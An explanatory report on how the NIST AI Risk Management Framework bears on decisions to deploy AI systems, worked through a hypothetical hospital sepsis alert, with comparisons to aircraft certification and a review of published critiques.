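# AI risk management frameworks and the decision to deploy: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its alternatives

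## What is a lifecycle risk framework, and what would it take for one to control deployment?

An artificial intelligence (AI) lifecycle risk framework is a set of practices an organisation can follow to find, measure and reduce an AI system's risks, from planning to retirement. The best known comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use on 26 January 2023 and is now revising it, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Congress had asked for such a resource in a 2020 statute. According to its *Executive Summary* (2023), the framework is meant for organisations of every size and sector, so a hospital, a bank and a welfare office could all use the same document.

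Recent US documents sometimes call AI "super intelligence" or "SI". On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use these terms, though the order left legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name*. Some agencies still wrote "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). NIST's topic page is now titled *Super intelligence*, but its AI Risk Management Framework keeps its old name.

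An organisation can follow a framework of this kind, complete every document it calls for, such as impact assessments and test reports, and still run the system exactly as it would have anyway. This can happen without bad faith, because the people who write an assessment may have no power over the launch, and the managers who do may never have said what result would change their minds.

### The lifecycle and the organisations in it

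Most of the vocabulary can be explained with a hypothetical example. A hospital buys software that reads patients' records and warns nurses when someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The AI lifecycle is the series of stages an AI system passes through. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024), from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists seven: planning and design, data collection, model building, testing, deployment, operation with monitoring, and retirement. For the sepsis alert, a software company decides what the alert should predict, gathers old patient records, trains a model on them and tests it. The hospital then switches the alert on, watches how it performs, and eventually switches it off. The OECD adds that the phases often repeat and need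 not run in order, and that an organisation may decide to retire a system at any point while it is in operation. The Australian government's *AI system lifecycle* has only three stages (discover, operate, retire), with deployment inside the second. Deployment falls in the middle of both lifecycles, and the question of whether to deploy can arise again each time the company retrains the model or the hospital extends it to another ward.

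The two organisations that matter most here are the provider and the deployer, which the European Union's AI Act defines in *Article 3* (amended text, from the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu). A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. For the sepsis alert, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer, though a hospital that built its own alert would be both.

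The division matters because neither party sees the whole risk. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, notes that developers often lack information about how customers will use a system. Deployers may not realise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. If the company tested its alert on general adult wards and the hospital turns it on in the maternity unit, the hospital may learn little about that unit from the company's test report, even if the report is accurate.

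A high-stakes AI system is one whose errors can seriously affect people's safety, rights, livelihood or access to services. The sepsis alert qualifies because a patient could die if it misses a case. Laws use narrower terms, such as "high-risk" in the EU and "high-impact" in US government rules, and attach duties to them.

### Risk and how much of it to accept

Risk combines how likely an event is with how severe its consequences would be. Suppose 200 patients a year develop sepsis at the hospital and the alert misses 20 of them. The likelihood of a miss is then one in ten, and the consequence is a delay in treatment that may kill the patient. The alert might also produce 900 false alarms a year, which are far more frequent than misses but far less severe, because each takes a nurse ten minutes.

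The two main official definitions of risk differ slightly. NIST, following an international risk management standard, counts good consequences as well as bad, while the EU's definition covers only harm. Neither definition includes a way to weigh a missed case against a false alarm, so somebody at the hospital has to choose one, openly or by default.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation applies its safeguards. If the alert misses 20 cases a year and nurses catch 15 of them by checking patients by hand every few hours, the residual risk is five missed cases a year.

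Risk tolerance is the level of risk that an organisation or regulator is willing to accept. Before buying anything, the hospital's board might decide to tolerate no more than three missed cases a year. NIST does not set a figure. It leaves tolerance to existing law and sector rules, and where those do not specify a level, it tells organisations to define a reasonable one themselves.

Risk acceptance is a named manager's or official's recorded decision to go ahead despite the residual risk. The alert's five missed cases exceed the board's limit of three, but the chief medical officer might still sign a statement that the hospital will use it. This could be sensible if nurses without the alert used to miss 40 cases a year, since five is a large improvement and the board probably chose its limit without looking at the old figure. NIST acknowledges that systems meant to assist or replace people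 need a human baseline for comparison, and that a baseline is hard to establish. But the officer could sign the same statement if nurses used to miss only four cases a year, when using the alert would make things worse. A record of risk acceptance shows who decided, but not whether any result could have led that person to decide otherwise. The person who signs is also rarely exposed to the residual risk, which, as NIST points out, falls on end users and affected communities.

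NIST calls the work of producing the figures in this example TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In ordinary engineering usage, verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it serves its intended purpose. The sepsis alert could pass verification by flagging every patient whose score crosses a set threshold, but fail validation because the warnings reach nurses too late to help. The definitions are still under discussion. In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for designing such assessments and, in its announcement, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), invited comments on how to define the four terms.

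NIST's *Appendix A* to the framework describes TEVV tasks for each stage of the lifecycle. At the design stage, staff check the assumptions behind the system and its data. During development, they assess the model. At deployment, they test the system inside the organisation's own processes and check that it complies with the law. In operation, they monitor it, track incidents and recalibrate it. NIST's *Audience* (2023) chapter recommends, as a best practice, that the people who verify and validate a model be separate from those who build and use it. These tasks produce evidence, but permission to use the system has to come from someone who reads that evidence and has the power to act on it.

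### Frameworks, standards, laws and licences

Four kinds of instrument can shape what a deployer does.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | A government agency, international body or industry group | Nobody, until an organisation adopts it or someone with authority over the organisation imposes it | No direct penalty |
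| Certifiable standard | A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Organisations that seek a certificate or promise compliance in a contract | No certificate, and perhaps a lost customer |
| Law | A legislature, or a regulator with delegated powers | Everyone within its scope | Fines, orders or lawsuits, depending on the law |
| Licence | A public authority, to a particular applicant, under a law | The holder; the law behind it also binds anyone without one | The activity itself is unlawful, and the authority can suspend or revoke the licence |

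The NIST framework belongs in the first row. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, classes it as non-binding. NIST also does not issue formal international standards. It can write a "zero draft", including one on TEVV, and submit it to a standards body, but NIST explains that this is a proposal the body will probably change. The AI Act, by contrast, is a law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its latest amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 8 July 2026.

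Laws and licences differ in what happens when evidence is missing. Under most laws, a company may act until an enforcer shows that it has broken a rule, so a lack of evidence usually favours the company. A licence applicant must satisfy the authority before starting, and has to wait while evidence is missing. A law can also work partly like a licence. Conformity assessment under the AI Act, for example, is a procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements, and in some cases an outside body carries it out.

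The boundaries in the table are less firm in practice. A government can order its own agencies to follow a framework that is voluntary for everyone else, and a hospital can write a standard into its purchasing contract. The contents also overlap. NIST publishes a table that matches items in its framework to clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. For instance, the framework's item on documenting a system's risks and impacts corresponds to the standard's clauses on impact assessment. One document could therefore serve both a voluntary framework and a certifiable standard, and readers could tell little from its title about whether anyone had to act on it.

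### Five elements of a binding deployment decision

A more direct way to judge any of these instruments is to look at the decision it leads to. A deployment decision is binding, in the sense used here, when it has all of the following:

1. a criterion fixed before testing;
2. evidence measured against that criterion;
3. a person or body able to refuse;
4. a means of preventing unapproved use;
5. conditions under which permission expires, narrows or ends.

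This test is the report's own, not from a law or a standard. An aircraft's airworthiness certificate shows each element of the test working in practice. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design with a type certificate and the manufacturer's ability to build to that design with a production certificate. The airworthiness certificate then confirms that the individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

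The criterion comes from statute, which in OpenJurist's copy requires an aircraft to conform to its type certificate and be in condition for safe operation. The second requirement leaves room for judgement, but the approved design exists before the inspector sees the aircraft, and the owner cannot choose the standard afterwards. If the hospital's board learns that its alert leads to five missed cases a year and only then announces that five is acceptable, it has described the system's performance but has not tested it against a standard set beforehand.

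Inspection supplies the evidence. The FAA has to make a finding about the specific aircraft, and the maker's good record with other aircraft is no substitute. Similarly, a brochure reporting high accuracy elsewhere would not be enough for the hospital, because the board's criterion is about missed cases among its own patients.

An aircraft's owner may apply for an airworthiness certificate, but only FAA inspectors and representatives authorised by the agency may issue it, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft*. The statute requires the FAA to issue the certificate once it finds that the aircraft qualifies, so the agency can refuse only on the ground that the aircraft does not meet the criterion. A hospital committee that can only advise would not meet this element, however expert its members. The chief medical officer would meet it only with real authority to refuse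 deployment as well as approve it.

Refusing approval achieves little if people can use the product anyway. Federal law therefore requires anyone who operates a civil aircraft in air commerce to have a valid airworthiness certificate for it and to keep to the certificate's terms, according to the text on the US government's GovInfo site. The regulation in eCFR's *Civil aircraft* section also requires a current certificate on board, which makes a missing one easy to discover. Neither rule physically prevents an aircraft from flying, but access to software can sometimes be blocked. For example, the hospital's IT department could refuse to connect the alert to patient records until it has seen the approval.

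The last element concerns what happens after approval. According to the FAA's *Standard Airworthiness Certificates*, a standard certificate has no fixed end date but stays valid only while the aircraft matches its approved design, remains safe to operate and is maintained under the rules. The FAA can revoke the certificate if the aircraft no longer meets those conditions, and OpenJurist's *TITLE 49* lists a separate section of the statute on amending, suspending and revoking certificates. When the agency finds an unsafe condition in aircraft it has already approved, it issues an airworthiness directive to correct it. The hospital's equivalent might be a rule that the alert is switched off if it misses more than three cases in any year or if the company replaces the model.

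Permission to deploy an AI system would need to cover a particular use as well as a particular product, which limits the comparison with aircraft. A buyer of a used aircraft can take over its existing certificate, provided the aircraft still conforms to its design and is safe, because it is the same machine. When a sepsis alert is moved to another hospital, different nurses use it for different patients, and its error rate may change even if its code does not.

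The five elements also concern only whether a decision is binding, so a board that tolerated 50 missed cases a year could satisfy all five and approve a dangerous alert. A hospital could satisfy them without government involvement by adopting a voluntary framework, setting its own limit, giving one of its officers the power to refuse, and having its IT department enforce the refusal. The hospital would then be both the applicant and the authority, and the officer would have to refuse a system that their own employer had already paid for.

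## What does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework ask of deployers?

A hospital that wanted to make such a decision itself might well start with the NIST framework, published in January 2023. NIST says it issued a formal request for information, held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The framework is very general because it has to apply to systems as different as sepsis alerts, credit scores and chatbots. It sets no maximum error rates and requires no forms.

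### How the framework is organised

The framework has two parts. The first explains how to think about AI risk and describes what makes a system trustworthy: it should be reliable, safe, secure, transparent, explainable, protective of privacy and fair. The second part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) (AI RMF is NIST's abbreviation for the framework), is the one that organisations apply. It has four functions:

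- Govern sets rules and responsibilities for the whole organisation.
- Map establishes what a particular system is for and whom it could harm.
- Measure tests the system.
- Manage covers decisions about its risks, before and after launch.

These functions divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a short statement of an outcome, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST seldom specifies how to reach the outcome or who should do the work. Organisations may pick the subcategories that suit them and take the functions in any order, and NIST says the Core is not a checklist.

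The Playbook, an online companion to the framework, gives more practical advice. NIST announced the Playbook's first complete version on 30 March 2023. For each subcategory, it offers suggested actions, questions to answer in writing, and further reading. The suggestions are also voluntary, and NIST says organisations can borrow "as many – or as few" as apply to them.

NIST does expect a usual order, in which an organisation puts Govern in place first, begins work on a system with Map, and continues to Measure or Manage. For the hospital buying its sepsis alert, that would look roughly like this:

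| Function | Subcategories | What the hospital does | Records it ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | Sets rules for all its AI systems | AI policy, inventory of systems, list of roles, procedure for retiring systems, backup plan for supplier failures |
| Map | 18 | Describes this alert, its use and its possible harms | Statement of purpose and scope, risk tolerance, impact assessment, plan for human oversight |
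| Measure | 22 | Tests the alert and keeps monitoring it | Test plan, test report, list of risks it cannot measure |
| Manage | 13 | Decides whether to go ahead, treats risks and responds to problems | Deployment decision, risk treatment plan, statement of residual risk, monitoring plan, incident log |

The names of the records are only examples, since NIST leaves the format to the organisation. But NIST explicitly asks for documentation in 37 of the 72 subcategories.

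### Govern: rules for every system

The hospital does most of the work under Govern before it has a particular product in mind. Managers work out which laws apply, list the AI systems already in use, train staff and decide how often to review the process. Two subcategories matter especially to buyers. Govern 6.1 asks for policies on the risks of other companies' products, and Govern 6.2 asks for a contingency process in case a high-risk one fails. Ward staff should know in advance, for example, how they will watch for sepsis if the vendor's servers go down.

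Govern 2.3, the first passage that bears on permission, says that executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks" when the organisation develops or deploys AI. In the hospital, this moves the decision from the data team to someone like the chief medical officer. But NIST does not say that this executive must be able to refuse, or must be a different person from the one who wanted the alert. The framework has no equivalent of the authorising official in NIST's separate security process for federal information systems. The heading above Govern 2.3 does say that the appropriate people should be "empowered" as well as responsible and trained, and a hospital could read that as a reason to give someone a veto.

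In Govern 1.7, NIST asks for procedures to phase out AI systems safely, without creating new risks. For example, nurses who have relied on the alert for two years may have stopped checking patients by hand, and a sudden shutdown would then leave those patients with neither protection. The subcategory covers how to retire a system, but not what should trigger the retirement.

### Map: describing the use, and a first decision

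Under Map, hospital staff write down the alert's purpose, its users, the wards where it will run, the relevant laws and the assumptions behind these (Map 1.1). They also set a scope (Map 3.3), for example adult general wards only. If someone later proposed switching the alert on in the maternity unit, staff could see from this record that it would be a new use.

Map 2.2 asks deployers to document the system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output. A buyer has to get much of this information from the vendor. Map 5.1 asks for the likelihood and size of each impact, good or bad. NIST lets organisations base these estimates on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. The hospital could therefore estimate 20 misses and 900 false alarms a year before running any tests of its own.

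Map 1.5, quoted earlier, asks organisations to determine and document their risk tolerances. It is probably the most important passage for a deployment decision, because test results are later compared with those tolerances. The board's limit of three missed cases a year would go here, because section 1.2 lets the organisation set the figure where no law or sector rule does.

The hospital could also satisfy Map 1.5 with a sentence like "we have a low tolerance for risks to patients", because the subcategory does not require a measurable tolerance. Nobody could compare that sentence with a test result.

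Tolerances can also change. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook's page on the last function, suggests reviewing them regularly and recalibrating them using information from monitoring and assessment. A board should be able to learn from that information, but the same suggestion would let it change its limit to five just after seeing a result of five, so the criterion would no longer come before the evidence.

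NIST writes that after completing Map, the organisation should know enough to inform "an initial go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. This decision is largely about whether AI is a sensible solution at all. The hospital might find that an extra nurse on night shifts would catch more cases than the software. A buyer would naturally consider this before signing the contract, when it is still easy to say no. Under the framework, the organisation continues to Measure and Manage only if it decides to go ahead.

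This first decision appears in the explanatory text about Map but in none of the 18 subcategories, so a team that works only from NIST's tables could miss it. Map provides information for the decision, but NIST gives no criterion for making it, so the organisation has to work out for itself what would justify a "no-go".

### Measure: comparing the system with the tolerance

Under the Measure function, the hospital first chooses metrics, starting with the most significant risks. It should also document the risks that it will not or cannot measure (Measure 1.1). One such risk might be that nurses get so used to false alarms that they ignore a real one, which is hard to study before launch. Regular assessments should involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both (Measure 1.3). A hospital that bought its alert can easily use its own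 clinicians for this, although they may still depend on the vendor to explain how the product works.

Tests should take place in conditions similar to those where the system will run (Measure 2.3), and the organisation should document any limits on how well the results apply to other conditions (Measure 2.5). A vendor's results from elsewhere are therefore only a starting point. The hospital could run the alert for a few months without showing the warnings to anyone on the wards, then check which patients developed sepsis.

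Measure 2.6 is the closest the Core comes to a pass mark. It describes a system that the organisation has shown to be safe before deployment, that can fail safely, and whose "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". The hospital's tests show that its alert leaves five missed cases a year, above the limit of three it set under Map 1.5. On a plain reading, the hospital cannot report Measure 2.6 as achieved until it lowers the risk or raises the limit.

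NIST's wording is much weaker for other kinds of harm. The organisation should evaluate and document security (Measure 2.7), examine and document privacy risk (Measure 2.10), and evaluate fairness and document the results (Measure 2.11). None of these subcategories requires a particular result. Suppose the alert missed sepsis twice as often in one ethnic group as in another. The hospital would achieve Measure 2.11 by measuring and documenting the gap. It could treat the gap as a residual risk under Measure 2.6, but it would then need a tolerance for unequal error rates, which many organisations may never have thought to set. In any case, discrimination law might determine whether the gap is acceptable, and under Govern 1.1, organisations should understand and manage their legal obligations.

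The text around these subcategories does list removing a system from use as an option when desirable characteristics conflict, such as when the more accurate of two models is also harder to explain. The other options include recalibrating the system and reducing its impact. NIST says measurement gives managers a traceable basis for the decision.

### Manage: the decision to deploy

Manage 1.1 covers the final decision, in which the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". This is the only one of the 72 subcategories about that choice, and it says only that "a determination is made", not who in the organisation makes it. Govern 2.3 partly fills this gap by making executives responsible for such decisions in general. Manage 1.1 is also not among the 37 subcategories that explicitly call for documentation, so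 a hospital could follow the text closely and file a long test report without recording why it decided to deploy the system.

NIST also does not explain how this decision relates to Measure 2.6. Manage 1.1 does not state that a system should not proceed if its risk exceeds the tolerance, although that would be a natural assumption.

The Playbook might have filled this gap. Under Manage 1.1, NIST starts by observing that AI may be the wrong solution to a problem, and calls it standard practice to weigh a system's negative risks formally against its benefits. Five suggested actions follow:

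- consider the characteristics of trustworthiness in that weighing;
- use test results when deciding how to treat risks;
- track risks and benefits over the whole lifecycle, including after launch;
- regularly assess and document performance and trade-offs;
- evaluate the trade-offs against real uses and impacts.

The questions that NIST suggests answering in writing are mostly about goals, such as what the organisation hopes to achieve and whether its metrics fit. The advice is sensible, but a team could follow all of it and still approve any system it liked, because NIST does not name a result that should lead to refusal. NIST refers readers to *When not to design, build, or deploy*, a 2020 conference contribution by Solon Barocas and colleagues, but the suggested actions do not list cases that call for refusal.

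Weighing risks against benefits can also lead to a different decision from staying within a tolerance. The alert fails the board's limit of three missed cases, but its benefits outweigh its risks if nurses alone used to miss 40. If the board had tolerated six missed cases and nurses alone had missed only four, the alert would have met the limit but made care worse. NIST does not say which rule should take precedence. A hospital that wants a firm answer has to decide this in advance, perhaps by requiring the alert to satisfy both.

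Manage 1.3 lists four responses to a risk that is too high: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The hospital could mitigate the risk by having nurses check patients more often, which would catch 17 of the 20 misses and reduce the residual risk to three. It could transfer some of the financial risk through a contract that makes the vendor pay damages, though the patients would be no safer. It could avoid the risk by leaving the alert off, or the chief medical officer could accept it. NIST puts no upper limit on the risk an organisation may accept, but the Playbook suggests documenting the procedures for accepting it.

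NIST's bluntest statement about stopping is in section 1.2, outside the Core, where it says that when a system's negative risks are unacceptable, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them. This goes further than Manage 1.1 because it specifies what should follow from a finding of unacceptable risk. But that finding still depends largely on the risk tolerance, which the deployer sets for many uses.

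Under Manage 1.4, organisations should document the residual risks they pass on to buyers and end users. A vendor that followed it would give the hospital a statement of known limitations, and the hospital would in turn warn its nurses. The framework doesn't require vendors to do this, so the hospital would do well to ask for the statement before it signs.

The other passage, Manage 3.1, covers third-party products. NIST suggests that buyers apply their own risk tolerance to what they buy, so the limit is still three missed cases even if the vendor considers ten normal. The Playbook also suggests looking for signs of a risky supplier, such as erratic software releases, sparse documentation and poor records of changes. It recommends that buyers set up their own tests of third-party systems that provide enough transparency without exposing the vendor's proprietary algorithms, but NIST does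 not explain how to do both.

### Switching a system off

Manage 2.4 covers withdrawing permission to use a system. Deployers should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes do not fit its intended use, and the people responsible for using those mechanisms should know that they are responsible. Here, "supersede" means bypass. In the hospital, someone on every shift should be able to turn the alert off, and the other staff should know who that is.

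The trigger in this subcategory is odd because a system can behave exactly as its makers intended and still do too much harm. Suppose the alert still misses 20 cases a year, as expected, but nurses come to trust it and stop the manual checks that used to catch 15 of them. The residual risk rises from five missed cases a year to 20, although the software has not changed. People could argue about whether that outcome is "inconsistent with intended use".

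The Playbook handles this better. NIST notes there that performance outside the intended use does not always raise risk, and lists situations in which an organisation may need to deactivate a system:

- the system has reached the end of its life;
- its risks exceed the tolerance;
- the organisation lacks the capacity to reduce them adequately;
- the feasible safeguards would not satisfy the law or other norms;
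- monitoring reveals an impending risk that nobody can deal with in time.

The second item covers the hospital's case, provided somebody is counting the misses that nurses catch as well as those of the software.

NIST suggests setting shutdown thresholds as part of monitoring and having a backup ready so that a shutdown does not itself cause harm. After an incident, the organisation should keep the evidence, look for the root cause and apply criteria for putting an updated system back into service. It should retire components that cannot meet those criteria.

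The Playbook is firmer about ending use than about starting it. Under Manage 2.3, NIST tells organisations to decommission systems that exceed risk tolerances, and it repeats the advice for third-party systems, for pre-trained models (general models that developers adapt to a new task) and for post-deployment monitoring. If the hospital took this literally, it would launch an alert that misses five cases a year, against a limit of three, and then have to withdraw it at once. None of the suggested actions under Manage 1.1 would have prevented the launch. The hospital can avoid this by applying the decommissioning rule before launch, which is in effect what NIST recommends under Measure 2.6.

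### Profiles for particular technologies and sectors

Because the framework is general, NIST and others write profiles, which adapt it to a technology, a sector or a use. An organisation can also write its own. The *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asks the writer to describe the system, its expected conditions of use and what successful risk management would look like. It distinguishes a current profile, which records the system's present risks and safeguards, from a target profile, which sets long-range goals. The hospital could compare the two to list the work it has to do. To make that list a condition of deployment, it would have to add that the alert stays off until the most serious items are done.

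NIST released its Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024. The profile covers AI that produces new text, images or other content, so it would be more relevant to a chatbot that drafts discharge letters than to the sepsis alert. It describes twelve main risks, including misinformation and weak cybersecurity, and over 200 actions for dealing with them, according to *Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, a summary by a group that gave NIST input on the profile. The actions correspond to parts of the framework, so an organisation that already uses the Core can add them to its existing work. NIST says the profile helps organisations choose the actions that best fit their goals and priorities.

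A second profile, for critical infrastructure, is at a much earlier stage. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out NIST's plans for it on 7 April 2026. Its examples include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks, systems that monitor industrial plants, and autonomous robots with fail-safe controllers. Operators in these sectors often need equipment that behaves predictably and loses functions gradually when something goes wrong. The profile is meant to help them turn these needs into requirements they can give to developers and suppliers. That could be valuable to a buyer, because someone can later test the system against requirements agreed before purchase.

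It is still unclear whether the profile will contain anything of the kind. Sheh and Stanley promise practical, measurable steps and support for rigorous testing, but they give no thresholds or publication date, and they describe the aim as "increased confidence to deploy" AI. The note does not discuss when an operator should decide against deploying. For now, NIST invites operators and suppliers on its *Concept Note* page to join a mailing list and comment.

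Some NIST documents with "AI" and "profile" in their names don't belong to this family. The draft Cyber AI Profile, for example, follows the structure of NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework.

### The revision

NIST's revision of the framework may change the text of the Core. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

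The clearest target in the Core is the category Govern 3, which opens with workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2 also call for demographic diversity in the teams that assess AI systems. Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of AI, but the terms "climate change" and "misinformation" do not appear in the Core. The Core's passages on permission do not mention any of these subjects, so if NIST made only the changes in the order, Map 1.5, Measure 2.6 and Manage 1.1 could stay exactly as they are, and so could the gaps between them. NIST may also decide to change more.

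In slides dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework as future work. NIST once planned to update the Playbook about twice a year, but now says the next update will come after the framework is revised. The home page of the programme responsible for the framework, last updated on 30 September 2026, invites comments on the TEVV-Athlon draft but does not mention a revised framework.

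Neither these documents nor the framework's page offers a draft of the revision. NIST's pages do not support reports on some websites that it has published a version 2.0. A hospital that finds "NIST AI RMF 2.0" in a vendor's brochure should therefore ask the vendor which document it means.

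## Can an organisation follow the NIST framework and still not know whether to deploy?

An organisation can complete every record that NIST asks for and still have no basis for deciding whether to deploy, because the nearest thing to a pass mark in the Core depends on a risk tolerance that the organisation may have left vague. The framework does deal with deployment decisions, although some critics write as if it did not. The Playbook contains a usable rule for refusing a system, but the rule is optional and easy to miss.

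### Three hospitals with the same test results

In this invented example, hospitals A and B buy the same sepsis alert, and each runs it for a year without showing the warnings to ward staff. Their results are identical.

| | All patients | Patients having cancer treatment | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed sepsis | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Caught by the alert | 180 (90%) | 30 (75%) | 150 (94%) |
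| False alarms | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| False alarms per true alarm | 5 | 3 | 5.4 |

The alert's sensitivity, meaning the share of sepsis cases it catches, is therefore 90% overall but only 75% for cancer patients. Both hospitals plan to switch the alert on and have nurses check patients by hand every few hours. They estimate that these checks would catch 15 of the 20 cases the alert misses each year, leaving five missed cases, four of them in cancer patients.

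At Hospital A, nurses currently check patients for sepsis every few hours and miss 40 cases a year, 12 of them in cancer patients. At Hospital B, specialist nurses check every patient hourly and miss four cases a year, one of them in a cancer patient. Hospital B bought the alert so that it could give those nurses other work.

If both hospitals follow the framework, their files might contain these entries:

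| Record | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use (Map 1.1) | Add the alert to the present checks | Replace hourly checks with the alert and less frequent checks |
| Risk tolerance, set before the trial (Map 1.5) | At most six missed cases a year | At most three missed cases a year |
| Cost of errors (Map 3.2) | Five missed cases, against 40 now | Five missed cases, against four now |
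| Fairness results (Measure 2.11) | Four missed cancer patients, against 12 now | Four missed cancer patients, against one now |
| Decision (Manage 1.1) | Switch the alert on | Leave it off |

Both decisions are sensible. Hospital A would avoid 35 missed cases a year, and its nurses would spend about 150 hours on false alarms. Hospital B would miss one more case overall and three more among cancer patients. It could add the alert and keep its hourly checks, which might be safer still, but that proposal would need its own estimate. NIST expects such disagreements and says organisations may have different risk tolerances because their priorities and resources differ.

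Now suppose Hospital C gets the same results, but its board wrote beforehand only that it has "a low tolerance for risks to patients". Its staff can document the five missed cases and the gap for cancer patients, and its executives can make the determination that Manage 1.1 calls for. But nobody can tell from the file whether five missed cases is too many. Hospital C could therefore follow the framework and still not know whether to switch the alert on.

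NIST's guidance that deployment should stop when risks are unacceptable does not help Hospital C much either. It gives three examples of such risks: significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. A missed case of sepsis is a severe harm, but Hospital C misses cases with or without the alert.

### Applying the five elements

Hospitals A and B each fixed a criterion in advance. The Core calls only for a documented tolerance, which Hospital C also has. NIST goes further in the Playbook, suggesting under Map 1.5 that organisations identify a maximum risk "above which the system will not be deployed", or above which they will withdraw it early, and record how they arrived at that maximum. No other suggestion would have helped Hospital C as much. NIST does not explicitly say that the maximum must be set before the test results are known, although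 an organisation that followed the functions in their usual order would set it first.

All three hospitals have equally good evidence, and gathering evidence is where the framework is strongest. They tested the alert on their own patients, looked at a vulnerable group separately and estimated the harm that remains after nurses' checks. But Hospital C has no standard to measure its evidence against.

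Someone at each hospital also needs the authority to refuse, and here the Playbook again goes beyond the Core. NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook's page on the first function, includes a question about whether the person who receives concerns about a system has authority to modify, limit or stop its use. It notes that some organisations give a designated officer both authority and a budget. In other arrangements it describes, testers work independently of developers and report directly to executives, partly to counter the sunk cost fallacy. A hospital that has already paid for its alert is at risk of that fallacy. A copy of the Map 1.5 entry on myctrl.tools adds that go/no-go decisions should remain independent of stakeholders' vested financial or reputational interests. A hospital that did all of this would probably have an officer who could refuse, but NIST presents most of it as questions and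 options.

The framework is weakest on preventing unapproved use. A ward manager at Hospital B with a login from the vendor might start using the alert despite the board's decision. An inventory of AI systems, which NIST recommends, could help the hospital discover this later. But none of the 72 subcategories is a specific recommendation to block a system until the right person has approved it. Hospital B would have to think of that itself and have its IT department enforce it.

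Hospital A also needs to decide when it would withdraw permission to use the alert. The Playbook's maximum applies after launch as well as before, so the hospital could switch the alert off if it led to more than six missed cases in any year. NIST also suggests that organisations record the most drift from a model's baseline performance that they would accept. Hospital A could set a separate drift limit for cancer patients, since a decline in their care might not show in the total.

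Hospital A could make a binding deployment decision by combining these suggestions with an IT block it designed itself, but Hospital C could skip nearly all of the suggestions and still claim to use the framework.

### What the critics say

The three main criticisms concern permission, enforcement and measurement. The broadest comes from *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) by Saparning, an engineer who proposes a licensing scheme for AI systems. Saparning argues that the framework specifies no "thresholds, decision rules, or outcomes". On this view, an organisation that complied fully would have descriptions of risks and plans to reduce them, but no licence, and could still not know whether a system is safe enough for a hospital, a power grid or a border checkpoint. Saparning concludes that the framework "stops short of authorisation" by design.

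Hospital C shows that this can happen. Saparning is also right that NIST sets no numerical thresholds and issues no licences, but the claim about decision rules is too strong. Measure 2.6 and the Playbook's maximum both work as decision rules once an organisation has set a measurable tolerance. Hospitals A and B applied these rules to identical results, and each got a clear answer. Saparning's summary of the framework mentions Map, Measure and Manage but leaves out Govern, where NIST deals with responsibility for decisions. "Full compliance" is also an odd standard for a document whose users may choose the parts that suit them.

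A bank regulator can require a bank to hold capital and also expect it to manage risk well. NIST's Playbook cites Federal Reserve guidance from 2011 on how banks should manage the risks of their models. Saparning overlooks this in contrasting NIST with regulators in other fields, who are said to issue certificates or impose capital requirements instead of asking companies to manage their risks. The contrast does show that NIST itself has no power to refuse permission.

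*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) focuses more on what happens after testing. It describes current AI governance as "primarily observational", in that organisations produce metrics, dashboards, audits and compliance reviews that often lead only to a report. It distinguishes monitoring, which shows how a system behaves, from assurance, which determines whether the system's use remains acceptable. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) similarly argues that frameworks including NIST's often lack enforceable controls across the whole lifecycle.

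The word "observational" is only partly fair as a description of NIST's text, because Manage 2.4 and the Playbook's advice on withdrawing systems both go further than reporting. But Alsayed is mostly describing practice, and an organisation may well follow the parts about reporting and neglect the parts about stopping a system. NIST concedes that using the framework will not, on its own, create the accountability or incentives that effective risk management needs. Alsayed's experiments do not show how often governance ends with a report, because they evaluate facial recognition systems and not the organisations that decide whether to use them.

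Alsayed makes a better case on fairness, where different measures can lead to opposite conclusions. The sepsis alert catches 75% of cases in cancer patients and 94% in other patients, so it is worse for cancer patients when judged by missed cases. But it gives them three false alarms for every true one, compared with 5.4 for everyone else, so it is better for them on that measure. All three hospitals can achieve Measure 2.11 by documenting both results. A doctor would almost certainly give more weight to the missed cases, but the framework leaves that judgement to the hospital, and Hospital C might record the conflict and never resolve it.

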